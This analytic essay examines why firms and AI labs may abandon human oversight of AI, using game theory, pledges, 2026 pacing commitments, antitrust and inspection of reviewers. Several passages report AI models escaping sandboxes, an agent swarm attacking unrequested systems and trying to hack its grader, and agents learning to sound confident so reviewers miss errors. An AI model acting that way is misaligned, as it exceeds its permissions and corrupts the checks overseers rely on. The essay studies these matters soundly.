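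Firms that keep human oversight can lose market share even while they grow. Suppose firms without oversight start with 1% of the market and grow by 13% a year, while the others grow by 3%. After 46 years, the firms with oversight will be about four times as large but have only half the market. Having almost every firm keep oversight at the start doesn't help much. If the firms without it began with 0.01% of the market, they would need only about twice as long to reach half.

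Biologists call this selection. It requires only that variants differ, pass on their features, and spread at different rates. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that the same process will tend to favour selfish AI systems and could lead to human extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on that paper, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to understand is selfish in this sense, even if it only does what its users ask.

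*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone if the teams are more efficient, even when their work reflects human values less well. A person would still take part in every decision, but the results would drift away from what people want.

But selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and people are still a large part of that environment. Customers who insist on talking to a person make oversight an advantage. The calculation also assumes that *s* stays constant for decades, although rivals may find other ways to catch up. Nobody has measured *s* for firms that drop oversight, and if it were 1%, those firms would need 460 years to reach half the market.

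Many organisations also face little competition. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, points out that government and subsidised industries make up a big part of the US economy and will be slow to adopt AI. Less productive sectors also tend to grow as a share of the economy. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but it costs more because barbers' wages have to keep up with wages in industries that have become more productive.

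This seriously limits the selection argument, which applies to firms that compete for the same customers. A hospital doesn't lose patients to an automated freight broker. But the hospital could still drop oversight to save money or effort, as programmers have done without much pressure from rivals. The state that runs the hospital may also face rivals.

In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) argue that when states compete, a technology that looks beneficial can make people worse off if it makes unequal forms of government more competitive. They write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people," a line Kulveit and colleagues quote.

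Competition between states has also helped ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues describe how states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. MacInnes and colleagues' claim can also explain this, since serving people was then an effective way to become powerful. The worry is that AI would make it less effective.

Historical evidence supports part of this. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological change and the international system*, find that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more evenly among states. This suggests that competition speeds up adoption, but not that adoption made people worse off. *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems* finds that competition speeds up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct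 rule. It also argues that leaders gather as many resources as they can whether or not foreign rivals threaten them. Competition may therefore reinforce what rulers already want more than it forces them to act against their wishes.

Governments can also use a tax or a fine to put firms without oversight at a disadvantage. If the penalty turned a yearly growth advantage of 10% into a disadvantage of 2%, these firms would lose ground, but slowly. Their share of the market would take 230 years to fall from half back to 1%. A government that wanted quicker results would have to order the firms to restore human oversight.

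Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will be tempted to evade such restrictions, especially when a restriction means giving up a lot of value. Suppose a rule requiring human approval costs a broker $1,500 a day, and breaking it costs an average of $2,000 a day in fines, so the broker obeys. If AI improves until waiting for a person costs $5,000 a day in lost business, the broker breaks the rule or hires someone to approve everything unread. A country that enforces its rules strictly may also fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

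### When retaliation stops working

Competitors who meet repeatedly can restrain one another, because each can punish the other later for cheating. Davidson relies on this to argue that stable cooperation is possible, since a few people in a few countries and companies would make the most important decisions and would probably be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two large freight brokers each get 3 a year if both keep oversight and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that broker gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each plans to keep oversight until the other drops it, and then to drop it for good. A broker that drops oversight first gains 2 that year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values next year's payoff at *δ* (delta) times this year's, the later losses are worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. They equal or outweigh the gain if *δ* is at least 0.5, so cooperation can last between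 two brokers who are even moderately patient.

The threat is weaker if a cheater might escape punishment. A broker that drops oversight might grow so fast that its rival goes out of business before responding, or it might keep a person on staff who approves everything, so its rival never notices. Suppose the cheater escapes for good with probability *q* and then gets 5 every year. On average, it gets 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) in each later year, compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation now requires *δ* to be at least 0.5/(1 − *q*). Once *q* reaches one half, the cheater can expect at least 3 in each later year, as much as if it had cooperated, and it keeps the extra 2 it gained at the start, so cheating is the better choice however patient the broker is.

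The result depends on what a cheater earns after it escapes. If it has one good year and then goes back to earning 3, the requirement is only 1/(2 − *q*).

| Chance of escaping punishment | Weight needed if the cheater goes on getting 5 | Weight needed if it goes back to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 50% | Cooperation fails | 0.67 |

A hidden breach threatens cooperation much less if it brings only one good year than if it creates a lasting lead. A lasting lead is more likely if dropping oversight speeds up growth, and might be more likely still if AI could quickly improve itself.

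One of Kulveit's co-authors gave Davidson two other reasons why leaders might fail to cooperate. They would have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct. Some leaders might also care so little about the distant future that they would let their AI do as it pleases after a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Others would then have to make similar deals to avoid falling behind.

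Davidson's case is strongest for a few leaders who can watch one another. It is much weaker for the freight market, where thousands of brokers would have to notice and respond to a breach. Punishing a cheater by dropping one's own oversight would also hurt everyone who had kept their word. Davidson's own scenario, meant to make the threat convincing, includes about twenty leading AI companies, hundreds of firms that adapt their products, and AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully aligned.

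### Reviewers who get out of practice

Firms that wanted to restore oversight would still need people able to do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and so becomes less able to take over when it fails.

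A freight broker's reviewers used to book trucks themselves, so they can spot a wrong price or a senseless route. After several years of approving an agent's bookings, they may be slower to notice these errors, and new reviewers who have never booked a truck may miss them entirely. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, the next version of the agent may learn to sound confident, which makes its mistakes even harder to catch.

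The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is suggestive but thin. The most relevant study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study measured doctors' real work, but it was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

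Other evidence is less direct. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, but they weren't supervising an AI agent, and brain activity isn't a test of skill. Interviews with experienced programmers found that they took shortcuts, such as assuming an agent would follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on personal accounts from people who found checking AI stultifying. The interviews and accounts suggest that people pay less attention, not that they have lost the ability to check.

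The difference between losing attention and losing skill matters because attention can come back after a night's sleep. When Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, they had probably grown tired or complacent, and nothing suggests they had forgotten what a dangerous command looked like. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to spend a year or more following people who supervise agents, give them the same test when they are rested, and compare them with colleagues who still do the work themselves.

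Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a long series of actions that a person has to follow as they happen. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not why people couldn't get better at it. They also argue that AI is improving too fast for people to adapt in time.

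People can keep a skill by using it, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the work themselves, without AI. If the freight broker had people book 5% of its 1,200 daily loads by hand, at 15 minutes each, that would take 15 hours a day, or nearly two full-time employees. The broker would pay their salaries to keep the ability to take back control later, while its rivals saved the money.

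## Can voluntary pledges hold when each signatory would gain by leaving?

A freight broker that wants to keep its human reviewers, but can't afford to be the only one that does, could offer to keep them if its rivals keep theirs. This is a conditional pledge, a promise that binds only if named others do the same. The broker loses nothing if its rivals refuse. How well the pledge works depends on how many firms have to accept and what happens if one later leaves.

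Real pledges of this kind are rare among firms that use AI. The companies that build it made several related promises in 2026, mostly about pacing, which means slowing improvements to the most capable models so that safeguards can catch up. Those promises cover the speed of development rather than human approval of bookings, but they show what close rivals are willing to promise one another.

### Ten signatures, or nine, or four

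In the ten-firm example, each firm gets 10 if all keep oversight and 0 if all drop it, and each gains 3 by dropping it whatever the others do. Suppose a contract obliges every signatory to keep oversight, but takes effect only once all ten have signed. Signing is then never worse for a firm than refusing, even though the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma. If any rival refuses, the contract never takes effect and the firm can drop oversight as before. If all nine rivals have signed, signing raises the firm's payoff from 0 to 10.

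Any one firm can block a contract that needs all ten signatures. If each firm is 95% likely to sign, all ten sign only 60% of the time. A contract that needed just nine signatures would take effect 91% of the time at the same odds, but it would also give each firm a reason to hold out. Once nine others have signed, the remaining firm gets a payoff of 13 if it stays out, compared with 10 if it joins. If two firms hold out, the contract fails and every firm gets 0.

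| Firms bound by the contract | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | – | 100 |
| 9 | 8.56 | 13 | 90 |
| 7 | 5.67 | 10.11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 5.78 | 40 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 4.33 | 30 |

A group needs at least four members to gain by keeping oversight while the rest drop it. In a group of four, each member gets 1.33 instead of 0, though the six outsiders do much better at the members' expense.

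Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies groups like this, in which countries agree to cut pollution with no world government to make them. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The group of four meets both conditions without a court. If one member left, the other three would get −0.11 each by carrying on, so they would stop, and the firm that left would end up with 0 instead of 1.33. A fifth firm would get 2.78 by joining, compared with 5.78 by staying out. But the agreement delivers only 40 of a possible 100. Barrett found more generally that such agreements attract many members mainly when cooperating adds little to what countries would get anyway.

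The group of four may not last in practice either. The example covers a single period, but over several years the firms outside the group, which earn 5.78, could grow faster than the four, which earn 1.33. The four could end up with so little of the market that their restraint no longer protected anything.

Conditional promises can in principle do much better than unconditional ones. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved that two players who can make binding commitments conditional on each other's commitments can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The commitments must take a form that always settles what both players will do, because if each promises only to do whatever the other has promised, neither has promised anything.

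The theorem assumes that the commitments are binding. For the brokers' contract to bind, someone would have to notice a breach and a court would have to enforce the contract. But a firm that changes its mind about a promise on its website can edit the page.

### Promises with a way out

AI companies have usually made their pledges in documents they write themselves and can rewrite. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

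Exit clauses can deter a company from dropping oversight if enough of its rivals have them. Suppose all ten firms keep oversight, and one could raise its payoff from 10 to 13 by dropping it. If one other firm immediately follows, the first firm gets 11.56. If two follow, it gets 10.11, which is still slightly better than staying. If three follow, it gets 8.67, so in this example at least three other firms need an exit clause to deter it.

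OpenAI's clause was a weaker threat than that. OpenAI could choose whether to react, and even if it did, it would remain more careful than the rival, so a reckless developer had little to fear. The clause mostly gave OpenAI limited permission to relax, sparing it the expense of precautions that a rival's release had made less useful. It also tied OpenAI's standards to the behaviour of developers that had promised nothing, since any of them could trigger it.

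Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, it was replaced by "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

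Kaplan's reasoning matches the bottom row of the original ten-firm table, where the only firm to keep oversight gets −3. Tech Trenches criticizes the change but agrees that one company pausing while the others sprint doesn't make the world safer. But the new policy gives rivals no reason to hold back, because Anthropic no longer promises anything in return. The old policy gave them no reason either, since they could expect Anthropic to stop at the danger point even if they raced ahead, which if anything encouraged them to race.

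Kaplan's objection is a better argument for a conditional pledge than for no pledge, since a company that pauses only if its competitors do can't fall behind them by pausing. Anthropic has set out its conditions for a joint pause but hasn't turned them into an offer that a named rival could accept.

### From June to September

The 2026 pacing episode began in June, when Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The same month, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed the statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

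*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that consensus might be hard to reach.

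In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

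He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed unconditionally only to outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside a bank, and said they would make any later promise verifiable. This commitment was fairly safe, because outside evaluators don't by themselves slow a company down. The other two steps would, but they depended on rivals and governments.

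Amodei thinks the pause requested in a widely signed 2023 open letter made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. In the essay, he argues that current models are a good subject for that research, so an extra year or two would now be useful. The delay would be justified only if researchers used it for that work.

Within hours, Altman said OpenAI would match the evaluator commitment (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted the shift towards safety would have downsides but thought it worthwhile. By that night, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also publicly agreed with the call, as Parekh recounts. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia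 sells the chips that all of them use, had publicly opposed slowing down.

Publicly endorsing the idea of pacing commits a company to very little. Altman's promise to match a particular measure is closer to a conditional pledge in practice, because one company acted and another followed on the same terms. The other replies supported the general idea but included no specific commitment that a critic could later check.

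### The White House accord

President Trump had dismissed calls to regulate AI, and Washington did not take up the proposal at first. On 29 September, he gathered the heads of the main companies at the White House and produced a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies had signed and that the accord covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and says the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

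The accord brought in more companies than Amodei's essay could, including Meta. It was a promise about how companies supervise themselves, not how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the ten-firm example, all ten firms could comfortably sign such a contract because it doesn't forbid the move that each gains from.

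In October, Altman presented OpenAI's staff with three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method. The companies had no common measure of model capability, so they couldn't have written down a limit even if they had all wanted one. In late November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and published the company's own figures.

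### The November essays

On 30 November, Amodei returned with a second essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for US legislation built on five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
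2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block a release, an internal use or a training run.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people taking part or understanding the process.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

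For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future models. He no longer thought promises were enough because, even if most companies behaved safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company". That argument applies if the harm is a single catastrophe. It applies less to a gradual loss of human agency, where one defector does only a little damage.

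This time Anthropic also announced measures that slow its own work. In what it calls an experiment, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. It had also delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

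The delay sounds larger than its likely effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project and used its model of AI progress to estimate what each measure would do. The model gives a median delay of only two to three days from postponing the training run, since Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting periods do more:

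| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland supports the waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, in his November essay, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

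The gap between six weeks and three days also affects how much the delay reveals about Anthropic. A company that would honour a joint slowdown can try to prove it by making a sacrifice that a less sincere company wouldn't make. Anthropic could lose customers by going six weeks without a new base model, so the delay is some evidence of sincerity. But a company that privately intended to race could also accept that risk if its researchers kept working at full speed in the meantime.

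Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

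*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey, and what would happen to one that didn't. Without those terms, it can't bind anyone. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after another sandbox escape, in its words "at a real competitive cost". But the pause was a response to OpenAI's own security failure, so it is weaker evidence that the company would slow down for the common good.

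### What each company had promised by December

| Company | What it did or committed itself to | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait, as an experiment; a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | A law with the five principles, including a 60- to 90-day wait and a slower pace for the industry |
| OpenAI | To match the evaluator commitment; its own temporary pauses in August and September | Shared limits on superintelligence, with proof of safeguards at each threshold |
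| xAI and Google DeepMind | Public support for pacing | – |
| Signatories of the accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | – |

The commitments in the middle column are all voluntary, and a company could withdraw any of them without breaking a contract with its rivals. The demands in the right-hand column are much heavier. This pattern is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

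Some practices spread in these months without a binding agreement. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei noted that the White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that a footnote in Amodei's November essay credits OpenAI with assessing the risks of its internal training and use since the summer. OpenAI also published a new framework on 18 November for managing a frontier model's risks from training onwards.

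However, no company had agreed with another on a maximum speed, and Congress had passed none of the five principles. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but one academic Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto whatever they pass.

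### Can good behaviour pay for itself?

Amodei uses the idea of a "race to the top" to explain why safety practices spread without enforcement. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

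In Olson's terms, this is a separate reward for contributing to a shared good. Suppose that in the ten-firm example, some staff and customers leave firms that drop oversight for firms that keep it. If this shifts payoffs in the same way as the competition for customers, but in the opposite direction, it cancels part of the 4 that a firm gains by dropping oversight. Once the reward is worth more than 3, a firm does better by keeping oversight whatever its rivals do. The reward works even when all ten firms keep oversight and none stands out, because the first to drop it would lose staff and customers to the other nine.

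Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the companies they turn down. His more serious objection builds on Amodei's concession that the strategy works best for a company at the front and that being there also accelerates the field. If the practices at "the top" are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, Anthropic is speeding up the dangerous race in exchange for spreading inadequate precautions.

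The reward for keeping a pledge also depends on whether workers or customers care about it. If an AI company breaks its pledge, a few hundred sought-after researchers can punish it by working elsewhere. But few people choose which freight broker to work for or hire based on whether a person there reads the bookings.

### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted a waiver from US antitrust law, and Constantin noted that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one.

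Antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements let them raise prices. Olson's firms, for instance, would all profit from agreeing to produce less, but the law forbids it. An agreement to release better AI models more slowly has the same form, whatever its purpose, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

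There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between rivals to move slowly. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case. Such an agreement can protect the public, but it can also let the rivals avoid spending money on something the public needs.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Much of what happened in 2026 supports the view that companies can do a great deal without an exemption. Anthropic independently admitted evaluators and delayed its training. Altman could admit evaluators too, because US law generally doesn't punish competitors for independently making the same choice. Companies can also publish safety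 research and jointly ask Congress for a law.

Their position is harder to defend for a binding joint limit, the arrangement that would help most. The ten-firm contract makes signing safe because it legally binds every competitor to hold back together, and agreements of that kind face the greatest suspicion under antitrust law. A company that holds back alone runs little legal risk but may lose ground to its rivals, while signing a joint limit protects it from those rivals but increases its legal risk. So the companies probably don't need an exemption to talk about safety or copy one another's precautions, but they may need some kind of official approval for a binding limit on speed.

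The government could approve a narrow agreement without granting a general exemption, and supervise it with outsiders present and no discussion of prices or customers. It could also impose the limit itself, so the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Amodei's November essay is closer to this second approach, since most of it is about legislation.

### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

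Many people who read the November essays thought the companies were trying to protect themselves. 凤凰网 took the title of its article from a user who hoped Google would crush the companies. Another commenter quoted there argued that Anthropic wanted something like a federal banking charter, that OpenAI wanted a freeze before its money ran out, and that neither wanted to face Google, open-source developers or China without government protection. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that critics had long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules written in its own favour.

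The critics can point out that in the same week Altman raised a joint pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui reported. A company that can't serve its existing customers gives up less by postponing a training run. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which seems inconsistent with the idea that pacing is a sacrifice.

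Anthropic replies that it has slowed itself down first and asked for rules that would bind it too. That is a fair reply regarding the training delay, but it includes little about the rules.

Those rules could favour the leaders or their rivals, depending on the form they take. Suppose the leading company has a capability of 100, its rival has 90, and each gains 10 every three months, so the rival is three months behind. A speed limit that halves everyone's progress would keep the gap at 10 points but put the rival six months behind. A ceiling would let the rival catch up. If nobody may go beyond 110 until safeguards improve, the leader gets there in three months and has to wait, and the rival draws level three months later.

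Amodei's fifth principle, a slower pace across the industry, could work like the speed limit. OpenAI's thresholds are closer to the ceiling. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies when a model advances the frontier, so it mainly affects whichever company is ahead. The rules on testing, evaluators and risk assessments apply to all frontier companies, but a rich company can more easily afford them.

A rule that serves the leaders' interests can still be a good one. The fastest skater in a hockey league might favour compulsory helmets for selfish reasons, but the helmets would still protect the other players. The leaders' interest is a good reason, though, not to let them write the details, and to check whether each proposal would still let a newcomer that met the safety requirements overtake them.

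### A slower race still ends at the broker's desk

A developer's promise to slow down can delay better AI, but it doesn't require anyone to keep a person in charge of existing AI. The second freight broker could still remove its approval step while using last year's model.

Pacing would give the first broker more time. Its five reviewers pay for themselves as long as the agents get more than one in 1,200 bookings badly wrong. If the error rate is one in 300 today and halves every year, the reviewers will pay for themselves for two more years. If pacing slows the halving to once every two years, they will do so for four. After that, they will cost the broker more than they save, and it will face the same prisoner's dilemma as before.

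Inside the AI companies, the pledges bear more directly on human oversight. A waiting period gives human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and embedded evaluators add people who could notice a problem. OpenAI proposes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. These measures keep people involved in making AI, but people could also lose control in many other places.

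A company could also pace its development carefully while expecting humans to eventually give up control to AI. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. But someone who expects such a handover could still support all five of his principles, since a slower and safer transition would suit them too.

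## Can anyone check that a rival still has people in charge?

A freight broker can promise its rivals that it will keep its human reviewers, but they can't see whether it does. Most remedies for the collective action problem therefore need verification, a way for outsiders to check that an actor is keeping its promise. A conditional pledge works only if the signatories know whether the others have kept it, and nobody can punish a breach they don't notice.

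In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 3 by dropping oversight. If inspectors catch it with probability *p* and impose a penalty *F*, the firm expects to lose *pF*, so the penalty deters it only if *pF* is more than 3. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 15. A regulator can make up for rare inspections with heavier penalties, but only up to what a firm can pay. If the most a firm can pay is 10, the chance of detection must exceed 30%.

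The chance of catching a firm that only pretends to keep people in charge depends on how often inspectors visit and how often a visit reveals the pretence. If inspectors visit 40% of firms a year and detect a pretence half the time, they have a 20% chance of catching such a firm in a given year. If they only ask whether somebody signs off on each booking, a firm whose staff approve bookings without checking them will always pass, so no penalty will deter it, however large.

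Penalising honest firms by mistake also weakens deterrence. If inspectors do this with probability *f*, staying honest lowers a firm's expected penalty by only (*p* − *f*)*F*. With *p* at 20% and *f* at 5%, the penalty must exceed 20 to deter cheating, and an honest firm would lose an average of at least 1 in undeserved penalties.

In an assurance game, checking can help even if firms face no penalty for dropping oversight. In the version where the shared benefit requires all ten firms, a firm needs to be at least 40% confident that all nine rivals will keep oversight. If it thinks each rival is 90% likely to do so, the chance that all nine will is about 39%, just short of what it needs. If inspectors' reports raised its confidence in each rival to 95%, that chance would be 63%.

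### A name on the approval line

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Some restrict only decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, as the European Union's data protection law does. Any nominal human involvement is enough to escape such a rule as written, so an agency has a reason to add somebody who approves whatever the algorithm proposes. Seven of the 41 documents call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely enough to test.

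Green also argues that people usually can't do the job these policies give them. Police in London who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct about three times as often as they were. American judges overrule algorithms that assess defendants, but often to detain people the algorithm would have released. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania, however, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

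A named approver is also convenient to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the technology's vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to show that its proposed form of oversight works.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, give an idea of how badly review can fail. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

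| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans. No patient depended on the answers, though, and few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong that often. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a simulated study in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without any advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which professional testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands, fits this pattern.

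But experts doing their own work do much better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four studies that didn't find the bias had experts doing tasks from their own jobs, and the studies that did find it in such experts found much weaker evidence.

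A randomised trial in clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether doctors given a chatbot's assessments copied them. Their clinical notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is good evidence against copying, although the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

A person who approves an AI's work may catch most of its mistakes or hardly any, depending on the job and how much the person cares about the answer. An inspector has to test the reviewers to find out which. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and calls for direct tests of its timing and effectiveness.

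### What an inspector could measure

Workload is the easiest thing to measure. Two-minute reviews allow 30 bookings an hour, so if the first freight broker's records showed each reviewer approving 300, the inspector could probably tell from the records alone that the reviews were rushed. But the broker could hide this by listing staff who never open the queue as reviewers, or by having software hold each booking on the screen for two minutes before it accepts a click, so a slow pace doesn't prove that anyone is reading the bookings.

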